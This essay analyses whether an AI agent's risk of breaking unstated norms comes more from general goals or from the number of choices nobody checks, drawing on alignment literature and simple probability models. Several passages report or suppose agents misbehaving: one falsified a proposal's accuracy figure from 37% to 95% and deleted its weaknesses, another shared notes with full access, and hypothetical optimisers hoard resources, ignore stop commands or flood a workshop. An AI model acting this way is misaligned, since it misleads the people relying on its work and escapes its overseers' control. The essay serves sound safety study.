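# Goal generality and the number of unsupervised choices: which exposes an AI agent to unstated norms

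## Two ways a delegated task can be open: a general goal and many unsupervised choices

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with tools that let it take actions such as running code, editing files, sending messages and placing orders. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The principal gives an instruction, and the agent works out the steps and takes them. These instructions are always incomplete. Somebody who asks an assistant to book a flight to Lisbon rarely adds that the ticket shouldn't use up the year's travel budget, but would be furious if it did. This is an unstated norm, a requirement that isn't in the instruction but that the principal, or somebody else affected by the work, still holds the agent to.

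Two features of a task can expose an agent to unstated norms. The goal may be general, so that many different results would count as success. Or the work may involve many choices that nobody specified and nobody checks before they take effect. Big, loosely worded assignments usually have both features, so the two are easy to confuse. Four tasks show that either can occur without the other.

| | Few unsupervised choices | Many unsupervised choices |
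|---|---|---|
| **Narrow goal** | Rename one file | Move 40 customer records to a new database |
| **General goal** | Improve customer retention by sending one of three pre-approved emails, with three choices to make | Improve customer retention by any means |

In the migration, everyone knows what the finished job looks like. But the agent must decide, without help from the instruction, what to do about a customer who appears twice with different addresses, another who asked the firm last month to delete her data, and a third whose free-text field mentions an illness. In the email task, the goal is general, since retention just means that customers stay, but the agent decides only which email to send, to whom and when.

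### What makes a goal general

Goal generality is the number of different outcomes that would satisfy the goal as stated. Philosophy of language has a closely related idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) describes a speaker with three sisters who says they will visit one of them. The meaning is clear, but the sentence leaves open which sister. The entry distinguishes this from ambiguity, where an expression has several meanings ("bat"), and from vagueness, where a word has borderline cases ("bald").

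Instructions can be ambiguous, vague or general. "Transfer the Washington records" is ambiguous if the firm has offices in both the state and the capital, but each reading is narrow. "Improve customer retention" is vague because it doesn't specify whether a gain of a tenth of a percentage point counts. Changing it to "raise twelve-month retention from 80% to 85%" removes that vagueness, but the goal is still nearly as general. An agent could meet it by offering a discount, speeding up support, or making the cancellation button hard to find.

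The number of outcomes that satisfy an instruction depends on how one counts them. If each of the 40 records presents one yes-or-no choice, the finished database can take 2^40 forms, about 1.1 trillion, and all of them satisfy the instruction. Counted that way, the migration has an enormously general goal, and "generality" becomes another name for having many choices. The two properties are distinct only if one counts outcomes at the level at which the principal would describe the result. At that level the migration has one outcome (the records are in the new database) and the retention goal has dozens. Choosing that level is a judgement call, and the claim that the two properties are distinct is most open to challenge here. Comparisons between nested goals don't depend on this choice. "Improve retention" is more general than "improve retention with a discount" however one counts, because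 everything that satisfies the second goal also satisfies the first, and many other things satisfy only the first.

The email task requires a similar judgment. It makes more sense to treat the clause about pre-approved emails as a restriction on means than to include it in the goal and call the whole task narrow. The goal is just as open with the clause as without it, but a person has ruled out most ways of pursuing it before the agent starts.

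Generality is also easy to confuse with ambition, difficulty and unboundedness. Ambition is how large a change the goal requires, and difficulty is how hard that change is to bring about. "Prove this conjecture" is ambitious and usually difficult, but it is narrow. A very general goal can be modest and easy, such as "make the office kitchen a bit nicer". An unbounded goal has no point at which the work is done. "Make this web page load as fast as possible" is unbounded but narrow, while "find some way to thank the volunteers" is general and can be completed.

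Neither how long an agent works nor how long a person would take on a task measures how many outcomes would satisfy the instruction, though people often use duration as a stand-in for an agent's freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's models, put the median uninterrupted stretch of work by its coding agent Claude Code at about 45 seconds and the longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, at over 45 minutes. The company calls this an imperfect proxy for autonomy, since a faster model does the same work in less time. It contrasts the figure with a measure of task difficulty, the evaluator METR's estimate that one of Anthropic's models could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Human completion time is a flawed measure of difficulty, according to Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026)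 in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, because it depends on the person's ability as well as the task's demands.

### What counts as an unsupervised choice

A decision point is a moment when two or more options fit the instruction but differ in something the principal or others care about. In *Atlas* (2026), a study of researchers trying to follow what their agents had done, one participant called such moments "forks in the road." He said the agent picked one of five ways it could have gone, and that the choice was a matter of taste, which he thought the agent lacked.

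A choice is unsupervised if the agent makes it without a person specifying, approving or checking the option before it takes effect. An agent's default is the option it takes when nobody has told it which to take. In one case from *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of agents that operate a computer the way a person would, the task was to share some notes. The instruction set no access level and indicated that the user barely knew the recipient. The agent, running on GPT-4.1, left the setting at "Full Access" and shared them. The goal was narrow, and the harm came from a single default. In another case, the instruction asked an agent running on GPT-5 to make sure that a proposal was accepted. The agent deleted the section on weaknesses and raised a reported accuracy from 37% to 95%, when it could have polished the grammar instead. This goal was general enough to allow either approach. Both routes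 exist, but two cases are too few to tell which is more common.

The words "before it takes effect" matter in the definition because an agent that lists its choices in a report at the end has been open about them but has given the principal no say. Even light approval counts as supervision. Another participant in *Atlas* followed the agent's top recommendation about 80% of the time when the agent laid out its options with reasons, and those choices were still supervised.

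A tool call, or step, is one use of a tool, such as running a command or clicking a button. The number of tool calls is only loosely related to the number of decision points. Copying 40 files one at a time takes 40 calls and may involve no decision, while a single call that runs a long script can settle twenty decisions. Wang and colleagues note that raw action counts depend heavily on which actions an agent has available and how it goes about its work, so they collapse runs of clicks into larger workflow steps ("edit layout and theme") before comparing tasks. This better measures how much procedure a task contains, but it doesn't identify the steps where somebody would have minded a different choice.

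The closest thing to a direct count of choices comes from data analysis. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) examined 223 analyses, 204 by AI agents and 19 by human teams, of one dataset and one question: whether football referees are more likely to show red cards to players of colour. The method separates the lines of each script that carry an analytic decision from those that don't, such as lines that load files or draw plots. It found 3,946 decision points, about 18 per analysis. Grouping mutually exclusive options gave 317 forks, or questions on which an analyst must choose one option. Balaji and colleagues call only 17 of these pivotal, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached the fork and genuinely split on it. The choice of how to estimate the standard errors carried the most weight in whether an analysis declared the hypothesis supported, and few people commissioning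 such a study would think to specify such a technical matter. This task therefore belongs in the migration cell of the table, because its question is narrow but answering it involves many choices.

The counts are imprecise, and eighteen is best read as an order of magnitude. Repeating the grouping on identical input gave between about 281 and 317 forks. Between 7 and 9% of decisions were silent, meaning they were in the code but not in the write-up, but that share roughly doubled when a different model read them. The tally is raised by conventional choices on which nearly all analysts agree, which are decision points only in a weak sense. It is also lowered by forks that human raters found had combined two choices into one.

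The instruction alone doesn't determine how many unsupervised choices an agent will make. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of people supervising web-browsing agents, many of an agent's assumptions arise at decision points that nobody could have predicted while planning the task, and asking the user about every one would be too much. The number can also differ between runs (complete attempts) of the same task, and it depends on the set-up. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a survey of the tools that developers build for agents, notes that an agent's autonomy comes from how someone configures the system, not from the tools it has. Changing one setting can take a coding agent from asking permission for each action to asking for none, which changes the number of unsupervised choices under the same instruction.

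Large-scale usage data don't yet measure this. Of 998,481 tool calls that Anthropic sampled, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. But that person may not have seen the choice that mattered, and an action that looks reversible still takes effect before anyone reverses it.

### Where published accounts of agency draw the line

Researchers have proposed several ways of breaking "agency" into parts, and none of them cuts exactly between general goals and unsupervised choices.

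*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) names four characteristics that make a system more agentic: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how. The paper's example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, judges which papers are relevant and assembles the document. A more agentic system needs only the topic. The goal is the same in both cases, but the more agentic system makes the choices about relevance and selection. Underspecification in this sense is therefore mostly about choices. Directness of impact, the degree to which a system affects the world with no human in between, covers whether those choices are unsupervised.

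"Underspecified" can also describe any instruction that lacks information about the goal, the context or the constraints. A general goal is only one form of underspecification in this wider sense, which applies to the instruction rather than to the system, as in Chan and colleagues' use. The migration instruction has a clear goal but is underspecified about constraints, because it omits what to do about the customer who wanted her data deleted.

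Chan and colleagues base their account of agency partly on principal-agent theory, the branch of economics about delegating work to someone with different incentives and information. They also distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but have no agency under this account, because they work in a confined setting and affect only the product they are making. In the terms used above, such a robot performs thousands of steps but faces hardly any decision points.

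Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents on autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can change, and in what kind of environment), goal complexity and generality. Their "generality" is the range of tasks and domains in which an agent can work, from a single game up to everything humans do with their minds. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of definitions, read the term the same way. Generality in this sense describes the agent's abilities rather than its goal, so a very general agent can be given a goal as specific as renaming one file.

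Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat choices as part of goal complexity, which they explain with a maze. Goal complexity increases with the number of steps in the path, the number of options at each junction, how much the agent must do in parallel and the size of the maze. A complex goal takes the agent through "many tricky decision points". Their profile of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, shows how much goal complexity differs from openness of the goal. AlphaGo gets the lowest working grade for generality and a low one for goal complexity, since it pursues a single aim, winning, through a complicated sequence of moves. Only the top grade of goal complexity, called unbounded, includes interpreting "underspecified objectives", along with an agent's ability to generate its own goals.

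A goal can become more complex and less general at the same time. For Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, adding a constraint makes a goal more complex, because "achieve X without letting Y happen" requires more of an agent than "achieve X". But a constraint also rules out some outcomes, which makes the goal less general. Telling the agent to improve retention without touching prices, personal data or the cancellation terms would raise the goal's complexity grade and leave fewer acceptable results. So even if more complex goals went wrong more often, that would be little evidence that more general goals do too.

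Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, come nearest to isolating unsupervised choices. They propose that regulators measure and cap agency along three dimensions: preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. Independent operation is the degree to which a system proceeds without continuous oversight, which they describe as making reasonable assumptions from context instead of repeatedly seeking clarification. This closely matches an agent settling decision points by default. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps to the same preferences and patterns of decision across tasks, which is roughly the stability of those defaults. The scheme does not address how general the principal's goal is. It is also still a proposal, and the "agency sliders" with which Boddy and Joseph hope to adjust each dimension inside a model have not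 yet been tested empirically.

Autonomy is the least settled of these terms. Wang and colleagues define an agent's autonomy level as the most complex class of tasks that it completes above a chosen success rate, which makes autonomy a measure of capability. Lassiter and Bent report an argument by Feng and colleagues that designers can set autonomy independently of capability, and that evaluators should look at how much involvement an agent requests from its user. User involvement is the relevant measure for unstated norms, because an agent that is able to finish the migration alone may still stop to ask about the deletion request.

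### Counting violations: N × r × h

With the terms fixed, the expected number of broken norms in a run comes apart into three factors:

expected violations = N × r × h

N is the number of unsupervised choices, r is the share of them to which an unstated norm applies, and h is the violation rate, the probability that the agent breaks the norm when one applies. Exposure is N × r, the number of unsupervised choices to which an unstated norm applies, whether or not the agent breaks it.

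The formula is true by construction. Suppose norms apply at M of the N choices, and the agent breaks them with probabilities p₁ to p_M. The expected number of violations is the sum of those probabilities. Since r is M/N and h is the average of the p's, N × r × h equals that sum. This holds even if the choices aren't independent. Across many runs, though, multiplying the averages of N, r and h can give a result that differs from the true average number of violations, for example if the runs with the most choices also involve the most sensitive material.

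Suppose, using invented figures, that the migration has 40 unsupervised choices, a norm applies at 4 of them (r = 0.1), and the agent breaks it 5% of the time. Exposure is then 4 and expected violations are 0.2, or one for every five runs. The email task has only three choices, so its exposure can't exceed 3. At that maximum, a violation rate of about 6.7% would match the migration's 0.2 expected violations. The general goal would therefore only have to raise the agent's violation rate slightly to reverse the ranking. If norms applied at only 1% of the migration's choices, its exposure would fall to 0.4 and the email task would very likely be riskier.

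The identity measures how often violations occur but not how much harm they do, so a mangled date and a leaked medical note count as one violation each. It also misses cases with no decision point. If the principal says "delete this file" and the file is evidence in a lawsuit, deleting it may well break a norm, but the principal specified that act.

A general goal could affect any of the three factors. It could raise N, because an agent that must first find an approach has more to decide. It could raise r, because "by any means" lets the agent make choices about pricing, personal data and cancellation terms, where norms apply more often than they do in naming files. It could also raise h, because a general instruction gives the agent less to go on when it guesses what the principal would want. But a general goal could instead lower h by revealing the purpose. An agent told to "improve customer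 retention" has a reason not to pester people, while one told to "send these emails" doesn't. Experiments that reword the goal but keep the task the same mainly test the effect on h, since they try to hold N and r constant.

People who think exposure comes mainly from generality attribute it chiefly to r and partly to N. They expect the email task to touch more norms per choice than the migration does. People who emphasize the number of choices focus on N. They think a general goal matters only insofar as it adds choices, and that a narrow job with enough choices will expose the agent just as much because small risks compound. A third group thinks both matter less than what the agent knows, and so focuses on h. An example given in passing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their point. "I ordered filet mignon" doesn't specify whether the meat should come cooked or raw.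 A diner who gets it raw will complain, but a butcher's customer won't. The order is equally general and leaves the same choice open in both places, and whoever fills it gets it right by knowing whether they work in a restaurant or a shop.

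## The view that exposure follows how general the goal is

The argument against general goals is that they allow more means and so bring more kinds of norm into play. An agent moving 40 customer records has no reason to touch the price list, but an agent told to improve customer retention has reason to change prices, search the support logs for unhappy customers, or offer refunds that the finance department never agreed to. A different norm governs each of these actions: fairness between customers, privacy, and the firm's spending rules, respectively. The wider range of norms raises r in the formula N × r × h.

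The other half of the case is that general goals blur what the agent is permitted to do. Anyone given an instruction can reasonably assume that it permits the steps it plainly calls for. A step outside a narrow goal looks odd to the agent and to anyone who later reads the log, but almost any step has some connection to a general goal, so the agent has grounds to treat it as authorised. The agent that inflated a reported accuracy had been told to get a proposal accepted, and a better number helps with that. If it had been told to correct the grammar, it would have had no excuse for the same edit. If general goals do blur permission in this way, they raise h as well as r.

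Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, warned that leaving servants a wider range of methods exposes their master to more accidents, whether or not the servants are programs (Minsky (1984), in his *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*). The master may find out too late that the servant misread the goal. But Minsky was writing about the range of methods, and a narrow goal can leave that range wide too. One of his examples is the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose order to fill a cauldron was very specific.

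### Genies, sovereigns and limited orders

The best-known vocabulary for this view comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which is about AI systems far more capable than people. Bostrom calls a system a genie if it carries out one high-level command, then waits for the next. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate and acts on its own towards broad aims that may lie far in the future. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, sums up Bostrom's position by calling the line between the two "fine", although the genie sounds much safer. He argues that each can imitate the other. A sovereign whose only goal is to do what its owners would have ordered a genie to do will act like a genie, and a genie that can predict its next order gains little by waiting for it. A stop command doesn't separate them either, since a genie that had gone badly wrong would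 ignore it.

The contrast between genies and sovereigns is also weaker evidence about goals than it looks, because the two differ in oversight as well. The guide sorts Bostrom's types of AI by goal-directedness and by oversight, meaning how much ongoing say people have in what the system does. A genie has a more limited goal than a sovereign, but it also comes back to a person after every command, so either difference could be the reason if genies are safer.

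In *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a more detailed case for limited orders. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) A task-directed AGI follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why this might be safer than a sovereign. The system can ask its user questions before and during the work, and its builders can limit its power to what the task needs. Each task is also limited in space and time. Finally, describing how to do one task safely, such as curing cancer without killing patients, is hard but may be easier than describing everything people value.

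Only the last of these reasons is about how much the goal covers. Asking questions is a form of supervision, and the other two reasons are about limits on power and effort, which a general goal can also have.

The comments under the entry show why the last reason still matters. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that limited orders add little safety and have a serious drawback, because a person must then take part in every medium- or long-term decision. He preferred an agent that predicts which orders its user would give. Yudkowsky replied that a cautious genie could make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. His reply gives the best argument for narrow goals in the exchange, which is that a narrow order lets an agent behave acceptably while understanding much less of what people want.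 Christiano doubted that the agent could manage with less understanding, since an instruction such as "do no harm" already requires good predictions of what the user would call a harm.

Yudkowsky's favourite example shows how much a narrow order still leaves out. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), the order is wildly ambitious but narrow: paint all the cars on Earth pink. The agent must not paint everything else pink to be sure of catching every car, use poisonous paint because it is cheaper, or run over people who stand in the way. It must also stop safely when told to, which includes switching off any machines it has built. Nobody giving the order would think to state most of these requirements. Christiano answered that the agent should learn them by treating the order as evidence about which steps the user would approve. If that works, what the agent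 has learned matters more than how broad the order is.

### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) offers a different defence of limited goals. He argues that advanced AI can be a collection of services rather than one agent with a broad mandate. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text or proposing a design. Services can be combined to do broad jobs, and consulting the user about what to build is itself one of the bounded tasks.

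Drexler's argument for safety is about incentives. Writers on AI risk often point out that some subgoals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, help with almost any final goal, which they call instrumental convergence. Drexler replies that it applies mainly to goals that concern the longer-term future. A translation system aims only to translate the sentence it is given, so planning to acquire more computers would waste effort and make it worse at its job. On this account, stronger optimisation can make a system safer, just as designing a car for racing leaves it unable to carry a busload of passengers.

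Drexler requires that the objective be bounded in space, time and scope, and that the system count resource use and unintended effects as drawbacks. A narrow goal alone isn't enough, and he gives a counterexample he heard from Minsky around 1990. Playing the best possible game of chess is a narrow goal, but turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery would serve it.

The condition about unintended effects also raises the problem of unstated norms, because somebody has to decide which effects are undesirable, and a principal who could list them all would have no unstated norms to worry about. Drexler proposes training models to predict human approval and disapproval, and using them to suggest constraints on a task. That may well work, but part of the protection would then come from the system's knowledge of what people mind. Even if a general goal is split into narrow services,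 somebody or something still has to choose which services to use and what to ask of each.

### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the most exact version of the worry. In their mathematical model, a principal cares about L attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. More of any attribute is always better for the principal, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent raises the stated objective as high as these constraints allow, and nothing else the principal wants influences it.

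The first theorem is that if this process settles, every unnamed attribute ends at its floor. To prove this, suppose the process has settled with an unnamed attribute still above its floor. The agent could then lower that attribute a little, put the freed resources into a named attribute, and score higher, so the process hasn't settled.

That alone needn't be bad for the principal, who may have gained more than was lost. The main theorem gives the condition under which it is bad, which is roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. When this holds, for any incomplete objective and any level of utility, however low, optimisation eventually drives the principal's utility down to that level or below, provided that some attribute left out of the objective can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary for this guarantee.

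Their example is a system that recommends content. The principal cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers name only revenue and quality, since well-being is hard to measure. The figures below use invented starting values and assume that no attribute can fall below zero.

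| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 17 |
| Part of the way | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6.5 | 19.5 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| End, if diversity and well-being must stay fixed | 2.74 | 2.74 | 6 | 7 | 18.5 |

At first the agent benefits its principal. Revenue is low, so a small loss of diversity brings a large gain in revenue, and a principal who checked at this stage would have been pleased. The trade then gets steadily worse for the principal, but the agent continues because its objective keeps rising, from 4 at the start to 8 part of the way through and 14.1 at the end.

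In one sense, this supports the view that general goals are the problem. If a goal sets minimum levels, leaving attributes out makes it more general, and the damage in the example grows with each omission. With floors at zero, the final utility is 20 if the goal names all four attributes, 17.3 if it names three, 14.1 if it names two and 10 if it names one.

The objective that does worst is to maximise a single attribute, such as advertising revenue, which most people would call the narrowest objective. The broad goal of making the service good in every way that matters does best. This ranking contradicts the view if generality is judged by how a principal would describe the result.

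The migration and retention instructions each name one of the many things the firm cares about, so they omit about the same amount. They differ in whether there is always more of the named thing to get. The proofs apply only to an objective that rises whenever a named attribute does, and a count of migrated records stops at 40. The model covers a narrow goal like "Make this web page load as fast as possible" but not a general one like "find some way to thank the volunteers". So it mostly shows the harm from omission under strong optimisation, which is different from the harm from generality.

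The remedies support the same conclusion. In the last row of the table, the objective still names only two of the four attributes, but the principal gains because the agent must leave the other two alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that holding a large and unknown set of attributes fixed is hard in practice. In their other remedy, the principal chooses a new objective at regular intervals, always naming the attributes that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement for as long as those attributes matter more than the rest, if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the principal to react. Both remedies remove the harm by limiting what the agent may do between instructions, even though the principal still can't name everything that matters.

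### Limits of scale and time

If relentless optimisation causes the harm, then a limit on a goal's scale or duration should matter more than the goal's breadth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that systems that optimise only for the short term could in principle avoid acquiring resources and preserving themselves, "at least to some degree".

A limit on scale isn't enough by itself. Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can never be completely certain it counted correctly, so it always gains a little by checking again with more equipment. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, describes a more reassuring case, in which a superintelligent agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would be irrational because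 it would delay the milk.

That is true until the milk arrives. Afterwards the agent has nothing else to do and, like the paperclip maker, it could devote the planet to confirming that it really delivered the milk. A defender of bounded goals can add a time limit, as in "deliver a quart of milk in the next ten minutes". Once the ten minutes are up, nothing the agent does can make success more likely. A recurring quota might also work. If an agent that must make ten million paperclips every year seized the world's resources to recount this year's, it would put next year's production at risk, since people would resist. On this argument, goals are safe if they are limited in both scale and time, and it makes little difference how many different results would satisfy them.

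Yudkowsky's version of the Sorcerer's Apprentice shows that even limiting a goal in space, time and scale isn't enough. In Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, a broomstick must fill one cauldron before 1pm. It scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full, and no outcome scores higher. But the broomstick maximises its expected score, and it can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full because its cameras or memory might be faulty. Another bucket always slightly raises the probability of success, so the broomstick keeps pouring and floods the workshop well before the deadline.

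Changing the rule for stopping helps. If the broomstick accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, it can choose one, carry it out and stop. Arbital notes that this rule still allows a plan that floods the workshop or has terrible effects after 1pm. Limits on effort and side effects have to be added separately. A principal could attach all of these limits to a general goal as easily as to a narrow one. For example, "Improve retention by Friday, spend at most £500, and stop once you have a plan that will probably work" is still a very general instruction.

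This is also difficult to apply to the agents people use now. Limits on scale, time or effort are a remedy for excess, like that of the broomstick that won't stop, but they do little about an ordinary bad default. For example, the agent that shared somebody's notes with full access had a small task that took almost no time.

### Choices as part of how generality does harm

The view looks weaker than its opening case suggested, because much of the harm seems to come from unbounded effort or missing supervision. Its defenders have a good reply, which is that comparing a narrow goal with a general one while holding the number of choices fixed removes much of the effect being measured. A study of smoking that compared only smokers and non-smokers with equally healthy lungs would miss much of the danger in the same way. General goals do harm partly by creating choices, so a principal assessing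 the risk of a general instruction should count the choices it creates.

Suppose one agent is told to "send last year's renewal discount to customers whose contracts end in March", and another is told to "improve customer retention". The first has perhaps six unsupervised choices, such as what to do about a customer who has already given notice. The second must first choose an approach, and each approach brings further choices. Suppose it makes 60 choices, that norms apply to 20% of them rather than 10%, and that both agents break a norm 5% of the time when one applies. These invented figures give 0.03 expected violations for the first agent and 0.6 for the second. Of this twentyfold difference, a factor of ten comes from the number of choices (N) and a factor of two from the share to which norms apply (r). Someone who held N fixed would report only a doubling of the risk, although the principal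 who wrote the general instruction would face the full twentyfold increase.

This reply correctly describes what a principal faces when choosing between two instructions and changing nothing else. It is less persuasive as a claim that generality is the underlying cause, because the generality of a goal is only loosely linked to the number of choices. The email task has a general goal and only three choices, while the narrow question about red cards took about 18 decision points per analysis. People who put the number of choices first conclude that the direct effect of a general goal can be separated from its effect through the number of choices, and that the second effect accounts for most of the exposure.

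## The view that exposure follows the number of unsupervised choices

People who put the number of choices first think norms attach mostly to what an agent handles, such as personal data, money, or files that somebody else relies on. Each time the agent decides by default how to handle one of these things, it could break a norm, however precisely the principal stated the goal. They start from cases like that of an agent moving 40 customer records, one of which belongs to a woman who asked the firm to delete her data. The instruction to move the records doesn't cover her request, and the agent would face the same problem if the migration were one step in a broad plan to improve retention.

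The principal would have to foresee these choices to settle them in advance, and writing an instruction that covered every odd record would take about as long as doing the migration by hand. A precise goal may even make things worse by reducing supervision. A manager who tells an agent to "improve retention by any means" will probably check on it now and then, because the assignment sounds risky, but may leave a routine migration to run overnight. If this guess about managers is right, narrow jobs will tend to contain more choices that nobody checks.

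### How small risks add up

Let n be the number of unsupervised choices at which a norm applies (N × r in the earlier formula), and let h again be the violation rate. Suppose that h is the same at each of these choices and that the choices are independent, so that getting one right has no bearing on the next. The agent then gets any one choice right with probability 1 − h, and all n of them right with probability (1 − h)^n. The probability of at least one violation is therefore

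1 − (1 − h)^n

This probability differs from the expected number of violations, which is n × h. The two are almost equal when both are small, but diverge as n grows because a run with several violations counts only once toward the probability. The probability is more useful if a single leaked medical note would bring in the regulator, and the expected number is if the violations are small and each needs its own repair.

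| Relevant choices (n) | h = 0.1% | h = 1% | h = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 40 | 3.9% | 33.1% | 87.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |

A low violation rate per choice can still make a violation likely over a whole job. An agent that gets 99% of relevant choices right will get through 100 of them without a violation only about 37% of the time.

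In the email task, the agent picks from three pre-approved emails to improve retention. To compare this task with the migration, we can assume for now that a norm applies at every choice in both. The migration has 40 choices, and the agent breaks the norm at 1% of them. The email task has three choices, but its general goal makes the agent much less careful, so h is 5%. The probability of at least one violation is 33.1% for the migration and 14.3% for the email task. Because the email task has so few choices, its general goal would have to raise h to about 12.5%, more than twelve times the migration's rate, to make it as risky as the migration.

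This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that a norm applies at every choice. At a violation rate of 1%, the migration is riskier than the email task only if norms apply at 16 or more of its 40 choices. If norms applied at only four, its probability of at least one violation would be 3.9%, and the email task would be riskier.

Supporters of this view can answer that r can't rise above 1, while N has no upper limit. The migration could just as easily involve 400 records as 40 without its goal becoming more general. If a norm applied at one choice in ten, 400 choices would bring the probability back to 33.1%. This is a good argument about large jobs, but in small ones, differences in r and h can easily outweigh a difference in N.

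### The same result without independence

Independence is a doubtful assumption, since one agent makes all the choices and can often see its earlier ones. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the formula that doesn't assume independence. The paper studies agents that overlook a safety constraint the user stated many turns earlier, rather than an unstated norm, but the mathematics doesn't depend on why the agent goes wrong.

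Call everything that has happened in a run a safe history if it contains no violation so far. Suppose that after every possible safe history, the probability that the agent breaks a norm at the next relevant choice is at least e. The agent then gets through the first choice with probability at most 1 − e. Of the runs that get through the first, a share of at most 1 − e get through the second, whatever the agent did at the first. So at most (1 − e)² of all runs are still clean after two choices, and at most (1 − e)^n after n. The probability of at least one violation is therefore at least

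1 − (1 − e)^n

With e at 1% and 40 relevant choices, this gives at least 33.1%, the same figure as before. This bound holds even if the agent learns as it goes or copies its own earlier decisions, and even if the choices get harder or easier, as long as the rate never falls below 1% while the run is still clean.

That condition is stricter than an average violation rate of 1%. An agent that breaks the norm 1% of the time at each of 40 choices could have anywhere from a 1% to a 40% probability of at least one violation. The probability is 1% if an agent that gets the first choice right always gets the rest right too.

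Shen and colleagues also allow the minimum rate to change from one choice to the next. If the minimum rates are e₁, e₂ and so on, the probability that a run is still clean after n choices is at most

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ) ≤ exp(−(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ))

If the sum in the exponent grows without limit, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, and an agent that keeps meeting relevant choices is certain to break a norm eventually. Having every rate above zero doesn't guarantee this. Shen and colleagues describe an independent process with rates of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These rates add up to 1, and the agent has about a 29% chance of never breaking a norm.

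Slower improvement delays the agent's first violation but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the chance of a violation is 1/101 on the first choice, 1/102 on the second, 1/103 on the third and so on. The probability of no violations after n choices is then 100/(100 + n), which is 71% after 40 choices and 20% after 400. With a constant 1% chance, the figures would be 67% and 2%. Shen and colleagues call their result a sufficient condition, not a proof that every agent must eventually go wrong. An agent might also reach a state from which no violation is possible, for example because someone has withdrawn its access to the data.

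The n in their bound is the number of "safety-critical opportunities", points at which the agent could cross the line. They say it isn't the number of conversation turns. Therefore, n is the same quantity as exposure.

Most jobs end, so the bound for a fixed number of choices is more useful to a principal than the result about eventual certainty. But a firm that keeps an agent will give it many jobs, and their risks compound in the same way. If each migration has a 5% chance of a violation even when all the earlier ones went well, the chance of at least one violation in ten migrations is about 40%. Splitting a broad mandate into narrow services, as Drexler recommends, therefore doesn't reduce the risk by itself, because the services together may still contain the same n unchecked choices.

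Some norms apply only to the combined effect of many choices. Shen and colleagues note that a series of individually permitted actions can produce an unacceptable state. Suppose an agent may give each dissatisfied customer a goodwill credit of whatever size seems fair. One £20 credit is unobjectionable, and so are three, but 400 cost £8,000, which the finance department may not have. An agent with only three choices to make would not reach that limit. The simple formula leaves out this point in favour of the number of choices because it treats h as fixed, while here h rises with the running total.

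### Separating the two effects of a general goal

Those who blame general goals are right that the choices often come from the goal, but the harm done through those choices may still be distinguishable from the rest. The indirect effect of generality is the change in violations that occurs because a general goal brings more unsupervised choices. The direct effect is the change that remains when the number of choices stays the same, either because norms apply to more of them or because the agent breaks norms more often.

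The earlier comparison between "send last year's renewal discount" and "improve customer retention" gave the first agent six choices, with norms at 10% of them, and the second agent 60 choices, with norms at 20%. Both broke a norm 5% of the time when one applied. Changing one factor at a time gives these expected numbers of violations:

| | Norms apply at 10% of choices | Norms apply at 20% of choices |
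|---|---|---|
| **6 choices** | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| **60 choices** | 0.30 | 0.60 |

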